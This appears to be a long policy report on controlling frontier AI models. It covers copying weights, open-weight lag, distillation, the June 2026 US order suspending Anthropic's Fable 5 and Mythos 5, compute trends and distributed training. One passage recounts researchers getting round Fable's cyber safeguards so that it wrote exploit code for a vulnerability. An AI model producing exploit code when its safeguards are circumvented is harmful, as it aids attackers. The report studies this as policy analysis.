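This would require the United States and China to cooperate on making the chips, with inspectors from both sides in the factories. An exporting country can impose a location check or a licence on its own, but its foreign customers then have to trust that country and the manufacturer about what else the chip can do.

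## Trained AI models as files that can be copied

Controls on chips limit who can train a large AI model. But training produces a file of weights, and a copy of that file will run on any suitable hardware, including chips that no government tracks. The company that paid for the training can lose control of the model if it publishes the weights, if someone steals them, or if someone trains another model on the first one's answers, which is called distillation.

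### What a copy needs to run

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) lists Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model with about 1.1 trillion parameters, also called weights. Developers can round each parameter to 4 bits with little loss of quality. At that precision, a model with one trillion parameters takes up 4 trillion bits, or 500 GB.

A trained model of about 500 gigabytes fits on one ordinary drive. A 1-gigabit-per-second Internet connection can transfer it in about 67 minutes, whereas a 14,400-bit-per-second modem of the early 1990s would have taken almost nine years.

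Running the model takes a computer as well as a drive. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are short words or parts of words, and the computer has to read every parameter the model uses for each token. Ergo uses only about 55 billion of its parameters at a time. If the trillion-parameter model uses the same number, the computer must read 27.5 GB for every token.

A PC that reads from a fast drive at 7 GB a second would take about 4 seconds per token, so an answer of 500 tokens would take more than half an hour. Four of Nvidia's H200 chips have 564 GB of memory between them, enough to hold the whole file. Together they can read about 19,200 GB a second, so they could in theory produce the same answer in 0.7 seconds.

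PGP fit on a floppy disk and ran on almost any PC. Smaller AI models are nearly as portable. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, was running a 27-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen on his laptop in November 2026. At 4 bits each, its parameters take up 13.5 GB.

Serving many people takes more chips, because the chips must hold each conversation in memory as well as the weights. In the example, the weights leave 64 GB of the four chips' memory free. Suppose, for illustration, that each conversation needs 1 GB. The four chips can then handle 64 conversations at once, and a million simultaneous conversations would need 62,500 chips. Larger groups of chips use less memory on duplicate copies of the weights, but more conversations still need more chips.

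Agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, need even more computing power because they can keep chips busy for hours, whereas a person chatting with a model spends much of the time reading and typing. On the same assumptions, a company running 10,000 agents at once would need 628 chips.

Chip controls still limit what someone can do with a copied model. A foreign company that downloads a trillion-parameter model can run it on a single server, but it must buy or rent thousands of chips to offer the model to a whole country.

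### How far open-weight models trail

Publication is by far the most common way for weights to spread. Raschka measures how far published models lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, he counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a general index of AI ability.

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it had grown by a day every day since. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

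Other measures give somewhat longer lags:

| What the test measures | Source | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open-weight model | Raschka | 93 days |
| General ability, best American open-weight model | Raschka | 177 days |
| Length of task a model can complete | Mozilla | About 4.4 months |
| Cyber ability, mid-2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber ability, with a newer model | Barry | 6 to 7 months |

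Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the lag from the length of the longest tasks that models complete about half the time. That length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lead meant they could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could (2^(4.4/5.5)).

Export officials worry most about AI models' cyber ability, because it can help attackers break into computers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the gap between open-weight and frontier models had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a different set of tests and put the newer GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, at the upper end of AISI's range.

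It is hard to tell whether the general gap is closing. Mozilla found that task length was doubling faster for open-weight models, every 3.9 months. But Raschka's figures for the lag at release rise and fall: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo. He points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lag is longer.

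If the pattern holds, a government that denies foreigners the best closed model delays their access to its abilities by three to seven months, until they can download a similar open-weight model. The encryption controls, by contrast, delayed strong encryption in ordinary commercial software for most of a decade. A few months could still matter in cybersecurity, since defenders with the better model could find and fix weaknesses before attackers had an equivalent. Because closed models keep improving, a country that relies on open-weight ones will also remain a few months behind.

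The lag also depends on companies continuing to publish their weights. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban could have stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo, but Moonshot and Z.ai are in China, and nobody can recall the models they have already published.

### Theft and distillation

A model's weights need to be stolen only once, because the thief can share copies. In March 2023, about a week after Meta announced LLaMA, an anonymous user posted the model's weights on a file-sharing network. Meta had been offering them only to approved researchers.

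Weights are harder to steal from a company that never gives them to outsiders. The company can also limit how fast data leaves the computers that store them. At 1 million bytes a second, enough for hundreds of pages of text, a 500 GB file would take almost six days to send, which would give guards time to notice. The limit would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive.

There is less evidence that anyone has stolen a leading company's best weights. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions reports that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding software weaknesses. The reports had a single source, and Anthropic said that the government had never raised the matter. Even if the reports were right, the group could have used Mythos without possessing its weights. The reported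 worry was that the group might distil the model.

Distillation does not require anyone to break in:

1. The developer of the new model, called the student, collects a large number of questions.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher, through ordinary customer accounts and saves the answers.
3. It adjusts the student's weights until the student gives similar answers.

A million answers of 4,000 characters each take up 4 GB, less than 1 percent of the size of the teacher's weights in the earlier example. The teacher's owner can look for suspicious patterns of questions and close the accounts responsible, but the developer can make the pattern less obvious by spreading its questions over many accounts.

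The student model imitates the teacher and learns only what it can infer from the teacher's answers. Distillation saves a rival some of the research and computing that went into the teacher, but the rival still needs chips to train and run the student. People who copied PGP, by contrast, could encrypt messages without dedicated hardware.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Anthropic often warns that DeepSeek and other foreign developers have extracted abilities from its models this way. Anthropic is well placed to know because it can see the questions its models receive, but it also competes with these companies. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of a student model's ability came from a teacher model and how much from its developer's own work.

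### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners, who used it to find weaknesses in their own defences.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

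At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report republished by News Times (2026). A foreign person was anyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States. The order therefore applied to a Canadian using Fable in Toronto, a visiting researcher using it in Boston, and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

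Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and without publishing a rule. The department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls Lutnick's letter the first known American use of export controls on a particular leading AI model.

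Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Checking passports would not have solved the whole problem. Greenberg Traurig points out that many companies had built Fable into their own tools, which passed on requests automatically. If a foreign employee used such a tool, an American firm could have broken the rule without anyone noticing.

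The two sides disagreed about how serious Amazon's discovery was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, the administration imposed the controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. The company argued that a model used by hundreds of millions of people should not be recalled over a narrow fault, since no developer can make a model's safeguards perfect. It later found that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

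Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated. If Anthropic was right about Kimi, the order could not have kept this ability from foreigners.

### Eighteen days without Fable

The government eased the restrictions in two stages. In a second letter, dated 26 June, Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter did not ease the restrictions on Fable 5.

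On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the two sides had worked to ensure that the model had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune 2026). Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the method in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often.

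In return, Anthropic committed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. It also offered to let officials test important new models before release. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter set no criteria for doing so and gave the company no right to a hearing or an appeal.

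The order denied access only briefly and had more effect as a source of government influence. Officials would now see Anthropic's models before foreign customers did, as they had with encryption products in the 1990s. The administration also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a limited group of approved customers, and the company agreed. Yet the president's executive order of 2 June had explicitly disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models.

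Members of Congress wanted to know how officials had reached the decision. On 18 June, Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published a letter asking what criteria the Commerce Department would use to restore access and whether it planned similar orders for other developers. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

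### Was this PGP again?

Some commentators saw the order as a repeat of the 1990s fight over encryption. LMG Security's *Washington Calls AI a Weapon* (2026), for example, compared the two.

The comparison is right about the law. In both cases, officials applied rules designed for shipments of goods to something people could get over a network, and foreigners could get a substitute. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that Z.ai released the weights of its GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and advertised access without borders. They add that a Japanese company soon promoted its own model as free from "the risk of export controls".

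But unlike Zimmermann, Anthropic could withdraw Fable worldwide in one evening, because it ran the model on computers it controlled and had never given customers the weights. It was also a company with a great deal to lose, and it obeyed within hours.

Anthropic's situation resembles Netscape's more than Zimmermann's. Neither company could tell which of its users were foreign, so many Americans got the version of Netscape's browser with weak encryption, and Americans lost access to Fable along with everyone else.

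PGP is the better precedent for published models such as GLM-5.2. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that an export control works only on something in one place, and that similar abilities were already appearing elsewhere. It concedes that Chinese models had not clearly matched Mythos and a control could still gain time.

Graylin and Rosenwasser go further and argue that such orders drive customers to China. They report that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 percent in late 2024 to about 61 percent of the traffic among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Nearly all of that growth came before the June order, so the order cannot have caused it. OpenRouter's data also cover only the requests that pass through it, which leaves out customers who deal with Anthropic or OpenAI directly. The evidence better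 supports the claim that foreign buyers have alternatives than the claim that they left because of the order.

Hoefer sees a disagreement behind the dispute about which models officials should restrict. They could restrict a model only when it lets an adversary do something that other available models do not. Controls would then be rare, and Anthropic's tests would be a strong objection to the order. Or officials could restrict any model with a dangerous ability, whatever else is available. Almost every leading model would then be a candidate, but officials would not have to wait for proof that an ability was new, by which time it might have spread. Hoefer thinks the broader approach will tempt officials because it is easier to administer. They would not need to know what every other model in the world can do.

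### Is using a model an export?

Exporting something usually means sending it abroad, but Fable's weights never left Anthropic's servers. A foreign user sent a question and got back text.

Rozenshtein thinks the legal framework was at least plausible. He considers the weights the clearest case for export control, because they are the technology itself. But a rule covering only the weights would have affected foreign employees at Anthropic who worked with them directly, not ordinary users. It might also have locked out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

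The Commerce Department's past guidance contradicted the broader reading. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department's export bureau did not treat remote use of software as an export, as long as the customer did not receive the software itself. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought it had none. The department's November 2026 rule on rented computing avoids this problem by requiring a licence for the chips in the data centre.

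The government could have replied that distillation turns access into a transfer, because a customer who asks enough questions can reproduce some of the model's capabilities. Harvard Law Review compares this to reverse engineering ordinary software, in which an engineer can, with difficulty, recover something like the source code from a compiled program. The export rules still allow a company to show a compiled program to a foreigner inside the United States without a licence, so the possibility of copying alone has not counted as a transfer.

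Another argument is that some of a model's answers are controlled technology. The rules cover information needed to develop or use certain products, including tools for cyberattacks. Just Security notes that leading models can probably produce technical information that both the arms regulations and the Commerce rules restrict, and that controls on weights do not address this. But in his letter, Lutnick required a licence for the models as a whole and did not say which answers were the problem.

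The letter's stated legal grounds were also narrower than its order, which covered every foreigner in the world. One was a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. A week later the government withdrew the challenged controls.

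### The 2025 rule on closed weights

The United States had already written a rule for weights, though it never enforced it. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, best known for its worldwide licensing of chips, also required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), it covered those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. 10,000 H100 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion calculations a second, would take about 290 days to do that many.

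BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* applied to foreign companies as well as American ones. It covered some weights produced abroad in facilities that depended on American technology, so a company could not avoid the control just by training its model in another country.

The rule did not cover published weights. More generally, the Commerce rules exempt technology and software that anyone can get freely, much as they have exempted public encryption source code since the reforms of 2000. A developer would have needed a licence to send a powerful model's secret weights to its own data centre in some countries, but not to publish similar weights for anyone to download.

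Officials had a practical reason for this, though it looks backwards if the aim is to keep the model from foreigners. They could check what a company did with a secret file, but could do nothing useful about one already on thousands of computers. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective, and that this is why agencies have imposed so few. The law they act under requires them to consider whether other countries are developing the same technology and whether a control would limit its spread.

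If open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, each protected file soon loses its advantage, and officials have to keep moving the threshold. A supporter of the rule could still argue that closed models are the ones worth protecting because they are ahead. Licensing would also give companies a reason to guard their weights well.

On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would repeal it. Many lawyers then described the rule as rescinded. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit agency, found that the rule was still legally in effect because the Commerce Department had not taken the steps needed to remove it.

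When Lutnick sent his letter in June 2026, the regulations still included a rule on model weights. It would not have served his purpose, because it controlled the transfer of weights and not the use of a model. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule deleted the category for weights. The government gave up its only published control on the weights files five months after claiming, by private letter, a much wider power over who could use the model.

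### Are weights protected speech?

Bernstein and Junger raised the question of whether the government can make people get permission before they publish source code. A licence requirement for published weights would raise the same question. The June order was a poor test of it because Anthropic did not intend to publish Fable's weights.

The argument for First Amendment protection of publishing model weights starts from the ruling in *Junger* that source code is speech. Researchers publish weights so that others can examine, test and improve a model, which is a normal way to share scientific results. A rule requiring them to apply for a licence before publishing would resemble the licensing system that the Ninth Circuit rejected in its withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion.

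The case against extending *Bernstein* to weights is that Judge Fletcher's reasoning depended on people using source code to explain ideas. A computer produces weights, and nobody can learn much by reading a trillion numbers in order. People mostly want them so they can run the model. That makes weights more like compiled programs, which Fletcher left out of her ruling.

A model's answers are easier to defend as speech than its weights are, because the answers are text that people read. In its lawsuit, Legion LegalTech argued that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from economic sanctions. According to Harvard Law Review, that description is arguable. But the exemption is part of the sanctions law, and the Commerce Department had relied on a different statute.

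Even if a court accepted that weights are speech, the government might still be able to restrict some of them. Under the test in *Junger*, it would have to show that the harm is real and that the rule would reduce it. Officials could probably show a real harm more easily for a model that writes working cyberattacks than for the encryption programs on Junger's course website. But they would have more trouble showing that the rule would reduce that harm once a foreign company had published a model that could do the same.

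## What could end AI's dependence on scarce chips

Once someone publishes or steals a model's weights, chip controls can do little to keep foreigners from using it. But the weights of the best closed models are mostly still secret, and a rival who wants the same abilities needs thousands of chips to train its own model. Encryption had no similar hardware barrier after ordinary computers became fast enough to run DES. AI would lose that barrier if training came to need much less compute, or if rivals could get much more compute despite the controls.

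### How long can a chip control deny an ability?

A simple model combines the two changes. Let *C* be the compute needed to train a model with some ability, and *A* the compute that an outsider can get. The control works while *C* is larger than *A*. Suppose that better methods divide *C* by *g* every year, while the outsider's compute grows by a factor of *h*. After *t* years the requirement is *C*/*g*^*t* and the outsider has *A* × *h*^*t*. These are equal when (*g* × *h*)^*t* = *C*/*A*, so the control denies the ability for

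*T* = ln(*C*/*A*) / ln(*g* × *h*) years,

where "ln" is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the ability needs 1,000 times as much compute as the outsider has, *g* is 3 and *h* is 1.5. The gap shrinks by a factor of 4.5 a year and closes after about 4.6 years. If officials could cut the outsider's compute to a tenth of its level, the gap would be 10,000 and would close after about 6.1 years. Tightening the control tenfold adds only about a year and a half because the gap shrinks by a constant factor each year.

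The model leaves out publication, theft and distillation, any of which can end the denial sooner. It also assumes that outsiders learn each better method as soon as anyone does, so it underestimates how long the denial would last if leading companies kept their methods secret.

### How fast the compute requirement is falling

For an outsider with a fixed budget, *h* is about 1.3, the factor by which the computing power a dollar buys grows each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives this figure and uses a *g* of 3. With that *g*, a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024.

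Other estimates of *g* differ widely. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, collected them in February 2026. In its *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives a best guess of 10 and an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, but he cautions that his answer could easily change.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, has published a higher figure. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* focuses on how quickly developers can match an existing ability, which is the quantity the formula needs. Despite the title, its overall estimate is about 20× per year, with a range from 2× to 200×. One reader replied that the data measured the falling cost of benchmark scores and overstated the underlying progress.

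Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a low-end estimate of the gain, about 1.6 when the amount of data and model size are fixed. This estimate does not include better data, which Ho thinks may account for most of the improvement.

The table applies these estimates to a gap of 1,000, with *h* at 1.3.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed (*g*) | Source | Time to close a gap of 1,000 |
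|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Gundlach | 9.4 years |
| 3 | Scher and Thiergart | 5.1 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess | 2.7 years |
| 20 | MIRI | 2.1 years |
| 50 | Epoch AI, top of the range | 1.7 years |

The estimates disagree so much partly because companies rarely disclose how much compute they use. With so few data points, one odd pair of models can produce an absurd estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and took roughly a fifth of the training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that carelessly compounding this fivefold gain over twelve months would give an improvement of 5^12, or about 244 million times, a year.

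More seriously, *g* may not be the same for everyone. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient when both used 10^15 calculations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the trend continued, it would be more than 20,000 times as efficient at 10^23. Most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could therefore have come from two changes that help mainly at large scale: the transformer, and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data.

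If so, a developer with few chips gains less from the same discoveries than one with many. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the apparent gains from better methods would have been much smaller without the growth in compute. Chip controls would then slow an outsider in two ways, by limiting *A* and by lowering the outsider's own *g*. The evidence is thin, though. Ho points out that the experiments stopped at 10^18 calculations, so the result for 10^23 is an extrapolation.

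### Denying an ability and keeping a lead

The formula describes a fixed ability, such as finding a certain kind of software weakness. Encryption is also a fixed ability. A PC that could already encrypt data faster than its modem could send it gained little from a faster processor, and a message encrypted with a sound 128-bit key is no safer if the sender owns a supercomputer. Once everyone could get a computer fast enough to encrypt messages, a government with faster computers no longer had an advantage in encrypting them.

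In AI, more compute still produces more ability. Suppose a leading company's compute grows by a factor of *k* a year and the outsider's by *h*. Both use the same improved methods, which multiply effective compute by *g* a year, so the leader's effective compute grows by *g* × *k* and the outsider's by *g* × *h*. The ratio between them changes by *k*/*h*, because *g* cancels out. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If *k* is 5 and *h* is 1.5, the leader's advantage more than triples every year, even though the outsider keeps gaining abilities that the leader had earlier.

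A chip control can therefore preserve a country's lead even if it fails to keep an ability from others. Officials should care about *T* if they want to stop a hostile group from ever having a particular ability, but those who want their own country's models to stay ahead should care about *k*/*h* and can tolerate a short *T*.

The lead lasts only as long as somebody keeps paying for it and extra compute keeps improving the models. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of about 3.3-fold a year, but this construction boom could end. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed international institutions that would rest on control of chips, and stated continued gains from compute as a key assumption. He accepted that the case for these institutions would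 be much weaker if scaling stopped working, or if algorithms or distributed training improved enough.

### When frontier ability reaches a home computer

AI most resembles PGP when someone else has already trained and published a model. Epoch AI compared the leading models with those that run on a single gaming processor, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500. On four measures of ability, the models that run on one processor were only 6 to 12 months behind. The data end in August 2025, and the real gap may be somewhat longer because developers are more likely to tune small models to the tests.

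*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score also fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It attributes a factor of about 3 to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition between suppliers.

Training on a home computer is much further off. Training a model at the 10^26-calculation threshold of the 2025 rule on weights would take 10,000 H100s about 290 days. Doing it in the same time on one H100 would mean closing a 10,000-fold gap. With *h* at 1.3, that would take 3.6 years if *g* is 10 and 6.8 years if *g* is 3. It would take longer if large developers gain more from better methods than small ones do.

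Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett, who works at MIRI, writes about whether governments could agree to halt AI development. That is a more demanding aim than export control, but both depend on governments knowing where the large clusters of chips are.

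Officials would be unable to find the training long before it fitted on one chip. Koopmanschap and Barten asked how small a data centre must be for inspectors to miss it. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which stands out on a small building in a satellite photograph. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or a supermarket. At 100, everything fits in a 12-metre container. A program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that.

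Suppose that training some model takes a site with 100,000 H100s today. Better methods alone would cut the requirement to 10,000 in one year if *g* is 10, or in about two years if *g* is 3. Below that size, officials would have to rely on sales records, informers and tracking features in the chips. The detection limit of 10,000 comes from one analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies can probably find smaller sites.

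### Training over ordinary Internet links

An outsider might not need one large site, because many people with a few chips each could train a model together over the Internet, much as volunteers in several countries corrected the scanned pages of PGP.

Training a model over the internet is difficult because the chips have to exchange a great deal of data. In ordinary training, each chip works on different examples, and the chips combine their results after every step. A typical home connection can upload about 60 million bits a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters this way over such connections, without any shortcuts, would take 5,000 years.

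Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how they avoided most of this traffic when they trained a 72-billion-parameter model with strangers who could join and leave as they liked:

1. Each participant downloads the current model and trains it on separate data for 30 steps without contacting anyone.
2. The participant's computer works out how much each parameter has changed and divides the changes into blocks of 4,096.
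3. It sends only the 64 largest changes in each block, and saves the rest to add to the next round.
4. A checking program tests a sample of the contributions to see whether they improve the model, and chooses which to accept.
5. Everyone adds the accepted changes to their copy and starts again.

Each change that a participant sends takes 2 bits for its rounded value and 12 bits for its position in the block. Sending 64 changes per block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits, about 146 times fewer than the 131,072 bits needed to send all 4,096 changes at 32 bits each. Sending once every 30 steps instead of after every step reduces the traffic by another factor of 30.

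The finished model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in its own data centres and released in 2023. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 for Llama, and 80.6 percent on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, compared with 84.3 for Llama. A group working over the Internet in early 2026 could therefore match a good published model from almost three years earlier.

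Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 calculations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token of text. That is about 1/200 of the threshold in the 2025 rule. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the Internet at the end of 2025 used about 1/1,000 as much computation as frontier runs. Internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year and frontier runs fivefold, so Internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held.

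Epoch AI thinks it is technically feasible to train a frontier model by pooling chips from many participants, but that organisers are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, simulated proteins for medical research. At its peak speed, it could have done about 2 × 10^25 calculations in 100 days, roughly what the leading models of 2023 and 2024 required. The equipment that runs Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a frontier run, but Bitcoin pays its participants. Training also becomes less efficient as participants are added. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, 10,000 participants would need six times as many calculations as a single data centre to get the same result.

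Training over the internet has not removed the need for AI chips either. Each participant in Covenant-72B was expected to bring at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are data-centre chips. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a newer system that needs less hardware. It reports an early run of a 100-billion-parameter model on single A100 chips scattered around the world, at about 65 percent of the speed of a data centre. The company that built the system supplied these figures, and the A100, though it dates from 2020, is still an AI chip.

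Distributed training mainly makes small, scattered stocks of chips more useful. A smuggler's customers could combine a few chips in each of many buildings, so a missing server matters more. Barnett suggests limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking Internet providers to look for the training traffic, but admits that a competent group might disguise it.

### Chinese chips

AI would still depend on special hardware if it ran on Chinese chips, but the United States could not withhold that hardware. Swiss cipher machines might have offered buyers the same independence from the United States if the CIA had not controlled their maker.

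Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will produce 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's chips will have less than 4 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

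Memory is the tightest limit on Huawei's chip output. About 240,000 of its 2026 chips will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 will use slower memory, and most of the rest depend on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled before American controls on it took effect in December 2024. That stockpile will probably run out this year. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028.

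Even an optimistic forecast for 2030 gives Huawei the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s. That would be a large increase, but still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. Huawei's manufacturer cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it fits only about half as many transistors into the same area as Nvidia's does.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the export controls, says that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, since a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's forecast for Nvidia in 2028. Both sources agree that Huawei is far behind, but they must be starting from very different estimates of what it makes now.

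A country far behind in chips may still have enough computing power to train a model with a given level of ability. Huawei's 2026 output equals 88 clusters of 10,000 H100s, and each cluster could in theory complete a run of 10^26 calculations within a year. Real performance would be lower, because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, it could not complete the run even with help from Huawei's engineers. More recently, the Chinese technology company Meituan has claimed to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is plausible. If Meituan's claim is true, Chinese chips can already train a large model, though not necessarily one as good as the best American models.

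Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, allows a rough check of the formula. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its computing power at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and projects 141,000 by early 2028, or growth of about 1.5 times a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts it at 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Suppose one developer trains a model with all of Colossus 2, and another uses all of Horinger for the same length of time. The gap in computing power is about 14 times. With *g* at 10, the second developer could match the first's model after about a year, and with *g* at 3, after about 21 months.

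Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. This is shorter than the delay the formula gives, probably because Chinese developers also buy, rent and smuggle American chips and learn from American models.

### AI systems that do AI research

All these trends depend on research, and AI systems are starting to do some of it. As one sign of this, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex programming tool completed very demanding pieces of code on about 2 percent of their working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8 percent a year later. This shows that programmers are getting more done, but not that AI methods are improving faster.

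Some researchers expect a feedback loop in which AI systems find better methods, which produce better AI systems, which find better methods faster. Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on *r*, the number of times training efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling the research makes training four times as efficient, and if *r* is 0.5, only about 1.4 times. The loop accelerates if *r* is above 1, and published estimates range from below 1 to above it.

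Ho thinks these estimates contain two errors that work in opposite directions. They assume that efficiency has improved threefold a year, and a higher figure would imply a higher *r*. But some of the gains they attribute to researchers may have come from using more chips. On balance he expects a shortage of compute to hold the loop back, though he gives perhaps a 15 percent chance to a 100,000-fold improvement in a single year. Phil Trammell, also writing for Epoch AI, argues that progress is also limited because even millions of automated researchers have to divide up their work and combine the results, and some steps have to wait for others.

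Faster research would shorten a chip control's life, but less than proportionally. If *g* rose from 10 to 100, a gap of 1,000 would close in 1.4 years instead of 2.7. At Ho's extreme of 100,000, it would close in seven months. The automated researchers also run on chips, so the companies with the most chips could run the most researchers and would benefit first.

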